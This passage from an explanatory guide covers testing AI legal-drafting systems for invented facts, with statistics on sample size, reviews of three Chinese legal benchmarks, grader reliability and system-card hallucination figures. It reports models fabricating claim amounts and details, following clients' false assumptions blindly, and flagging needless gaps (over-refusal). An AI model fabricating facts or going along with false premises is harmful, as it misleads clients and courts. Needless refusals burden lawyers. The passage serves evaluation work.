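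Accuracy becomes even more misleading when most files are complete. If only 100 of an office's next 1,000 files lacked a needed fact, then at the same rates the cautious system would be right in 905 cases and the bold one in 985. But the bold system would invent facts in about 13 claims and the cautious one in 2. An office that chose by accuracy would choose the bold system. The cautious system asks about eight more needless questions for each invention it avoids, so by the threshold from Demir's test it is the better choice if an invention does more than about eight times as much harm as a needless question.

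The cautious system, however, has an over-refusal rate of 10%. In those 1,000 files, it would flag 95 real gaps but also give false warnings on 90 of the 900 complete files, so nearly half its warnings would be wrong.

### How many cases are enough

A clean result from a small test says little. Suppose a system drafts *n* independent cases without inventing anything. If it really invents facts at a rate *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

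(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Clean cases | Fabrication rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 15 | About 20% |
| 60 | About 5% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

Even if all 15 of Lauritsen and Westermann's documents had been free of invention, the result would have been compatible with a model that invents something in nearly one document in five. (The exact bound for 15 cases is 18%, because the approximation is slightly too high for small samples.)

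The rule of three applies only when there are no failures. A single invention in 300 cases raises the bound to about 1.6%. For the cautious system, which invented facts in 6 of 300 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 4.3%.

These figures also assume that the cases are independent, but variants of one file are not. An office could get 300 drafts from Torres's file by running each of the twelve deletions 25 times, but every draft would involve the same short contract, simple dispute and clearly written note. If the system invents hours only when a rota is badly scanned or two employers have similar names, those 300 drafts would not reveal it. Repeated runs of one file show how much the output varies, but not how the system handles other files.

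A better test has many files with a few variants of each. Statisticians estimate how much such a sample is worth with a simple formula:

effective cases = total cases ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of variants per file, and ρ measures how closely results from the same file resemble each other, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Take 300 clean drafts made from 30 files, with ten variants of each:

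| ρ | Effective cases | Upper bound on the fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

An office can't estimate ρ from a run with no failures, because it has none to compare. A cautious office would therefore report the number of separate files as well as the number of drafts, and treat the 1% as the best case.

### What three published drafting tests measure

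Three tests based on Chinese cases come close to drafting from a case file, but none involves removing facts. *CaseGen* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) has models write parts of court documents from evidence. *ClaimGen-CN* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has them turn a plaintiff's account into a list of demands. *PLawBench* covers interviewing a client, analysing a case and drafting a claim or defence.

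| Test | What the model gets | Does it test missing facts? | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CaseGen* | Complete evidence in 500 cases | No | 4.5 to 6.2 out of 10, depending on the task |
| *ClaimGen-CN* | The plaintiff's account in 1,000 cases | Not deliberately | 62 out of 100 for factuality, 69 for clarity |
| *PLawBench*, consultation | 60 client stories with facts left out | Yes, but only whether the model asks about them | 80% |
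| *PLawBench*, drafting | 40 disorganised client stories | No, it grades complete documents | 69% |

Published Chinese judgments usually name the evidence without giving its contents, so Li and colleagues had legal experts fill in each item until a reader could reconstruct all the facts the court had found. The models then wrote a defence statement, the facts, the legal reasoning and the judgment as four separate tasks. For each task, they received the real text of the earlier parts instead of their own, so that mistakes in one part would not carry over into later ones. Of the nine models tested, Qwen2.5-72B scored highest on three tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on the facts, with 4.75 out of 10.

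The experiment removed facts by accident, because the researchers cut text from the middle of the evidence when it was too long for a model. LexiLaw, a legal model, could take only 2,048 tokens, while the evidence averaged about 5,600 Chinese characters per case. LexiLaw scored 1.18 for its account of the facts, but that score doesn't show whether it invented the lost evidence or left it out. A removal test would record which it did. The dataset would be easy to adapt for this test because the experts linked each item of evidence to an event in the court's findings. A tester could remove one item and know which event the draft should no longer assert.

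*ClaimGen-CN* contains another accidental example. Its test set includes only cases in which the court fully supported the plaintiff. Six models received the facts and a one-sentence instruction to generate the claims. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest and GPT-4o scored 48 for factuality. In the case printed in the paper, the plaintiff was injured in an argument at a station and wanted the defendant to pay for further treatment, but the account doesn't include the cost of the treatment.

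GPT-4o left the amount open, to be filled in from the bills. Llama 3.1 wrote a claim for 12,000 yuan, plus 1,000 for nutrition. Claude 3.5 wrote a claim for compensation from two defendants under a salary agreement, for a period whose end date came before its start date. The plaintiff had asked for 16,000 yuan, a figure that no model could have found in the file. A model that wrote "16,000 yuan" would have matched the reference answer only by chance, because it would have had to invent the figure.

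The grades partly reflected this. Llama got 2 out of 5 for factuality and GPT-4o got 4, but both got 4 for clarity. Zhou and colleagues define clarity as being specific, for example about the amount of compensation, so when the account gives no amount, a model can score higher for clarity by making one up.

The consultation task in *PLawBench* comes closest to testing how models handle missing facts. Legal experts adapted real cases into stories in which the client leaves out or hides something important. The model earns three points for asking about a fact that decides the case, two points for a fact that substantially affects it, and one point for a detail. GPT-5.2 earned 80% of the available points, Claude Opus 4.5 earned 69%, and GPT-4o earned 48%.

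But the prompt tells the model to ask at least 25 questions and write nothing else, so the model doesn't have to notice on its own that the story is incomplete. Nor does the test show what the model would draft if the client couldn't answer. The test also includes no complete stories as controls, so it can't measure over-refusal.

The drafting task could encourage models to invent facts. The prompt requires a document of 2,500 to 3,000 characters, however little the client said. The marking scheme deducts ten points for leaving out an essential element, such as information about a party, and has no rule for placeholders. If the client never gave the defendant's address, a model that leaves a placeholder may therefore score lower than one that makes up an address.

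The results also support including false assumptions in a removal test, because models, particularly DeepSeek and Kimi, tended to follow a client's instructions blindly, for example by drafting a claim for someone who had no right to sue or filing it in the wrong court. The study lists both GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 at 69% for drafting, though GPT-5.2's separate scores for claims and defences average only 61%.

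### Grading the drafts

Ordinary software can grade much of a removal test by exact match. In a case without the March hours, it checks that the draft contains a placeholder for the hours and no number of hours or total. In a control case, it checks for "52 hours" and "$936.00". These checks take little computing power and give the same result every time. They miss invented facts that are worded differently, such as "she worked two full weeks", and false details unrelated to the deleted fact, such as "dedicated employee".

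A language model can look for invented facts by comparing the whole draft with the file. Lawyers still need to settle doubtful cases, such as whether a phrase is a fair inference from the file, and to check the model's grading.

To check the model's grades, lawyers should grade a sample that includes every draft any grader has flagged, a random selection of the rest, and some drafts in which a lawyer has planted an invention. A purely random sample contains too few inventions when they are rare. If 2% of drafts contain an invention, a random sample of 100 has about two, and a grader that never reports any would agree with the lawyers 98% of the time. At least two lawyers should grade each draft independently, without first seeing the model's grades.

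The planted inventions also help correct the grader's count. If the model grader finds 40 of 50 planted inventions, it catches about 80%. If it also finds 6 real ones, the true number is probably nearer to 6 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5. This works only if the planted inventions are about as hard to find as the real ones.

All three Chinese tests used a model as the main grader and compared its grades with people's, and their results show how grading can go wrong. Li and colleagues had three legal experts grade 600 texts written by three of the models. The experts' agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was only 0.43 to 0.54. Giving a court document a mark out of ten is hard. Whether a draft states how many hours Torres worked is a much narrower question, and lawyers should agree on it more often.

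They report a correlation of 0.75 between the experts' grades and those of GPT-4o, and conclude that GPT-4o is a reliable alternative. But the published averages give exactly the same figure if one ranks only the three models on each task and averages the four results. The same method also reproduces their other two correlations. So 0.75 appears to mean that GPT-4o put three models in roughly the same order as the experts did. It doesn't show that GPT-4o graded individual documents correctly, which an office needs to know when it counts inventions.

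Zhou and colleagues compared individual factuality grades from GPT-4o and human graders on 100 texts, and found that they differed by an average of 0.19 on a five-point scale. All 100 texts came from DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring model, so the comparison doesn't show how well GPT-4o grades worse drafts, which contain more invented facts.

The *PLawBench* researchers tried three graders before choosing one. Each figure is the correlation with human experts:

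| Grader | Case analysis | Drafting | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

The researchers chose Gemini as the grader. GPT-5.1 graded case analysis as well as Gemini did but was poor at grading questions to clients, so an office can't assume that a grader that works for one kind of document will work for another. All three graders were worse at grading drafting than at their best task, and even 0.75 leaves plenty of room for disagreement about a particular draft.

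### What system cards report, and when to test again

For most major models, AI developers publish a *system card* that describes how they tested the model. Anthropic's cards include a test that resembles the removal test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set asks for work with tools that the model doesn't have. The other refers to missing material, such as an attachment that nobody attached or a template with an unfilled blank.

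Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of the prompts about tools and 93.8% of those about missing material. Claude Opus 4.7 later scored 91.8% on missing material. With 500 prompts for each model, that two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

About one response in sixteen from Mythos Preview therefore made up something about missing material. A missing attachment should be easier to notice than a single missing fact in a file that looks complete, so the rate for a case like Torres's could well be higher. However, a drafting system with a fact table and placeholders might lower it.

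Two later versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* for them (2026), published in September, reports that the model was less likely than earlier ones to hallucinate its inputs. But on factual questions that it had to answer from memory, it abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Drafting from a case file depends mostly on how the model handles its inputs. How it answers from memory matters when the file has a gap and the model falls back on what its training suggests such documents usually say.

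That card was out of date within ten weeks, on 9 November, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version. An office whose supplier switched to it would have had a different drafting system without changing anything itself. GPT-4o's results in the two trade secret experiments suggest that small changes to a prompt can matter just as much.

The office should repeat the removal test whenever the model, the prompt, the list of required facts or the software that reads documents changes. It should run the old and new versions on the same cases and examine those where the results differ. Suppose the old version invented facts in 6 of 300 cases and the new one in 14, with 3 cases in common. The new version then failed in 11 cases where the old one didn't, and the old version failed in 3 where the new one didn't. If both versions were equally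 likely to invent facts and the cases were independent, a split at least this bad for the new version would happen about 3% of the time, so the office should probably keep the old version while it investigates.

The office may not be able to keep using the old model, since the supplier can withdraw it. Prompt writers can also easily keep adjusting a prompt until it passes a familiar set of cases. The office should hide some of the test files from them, and replace those files once anyone has used them to fix a problem.
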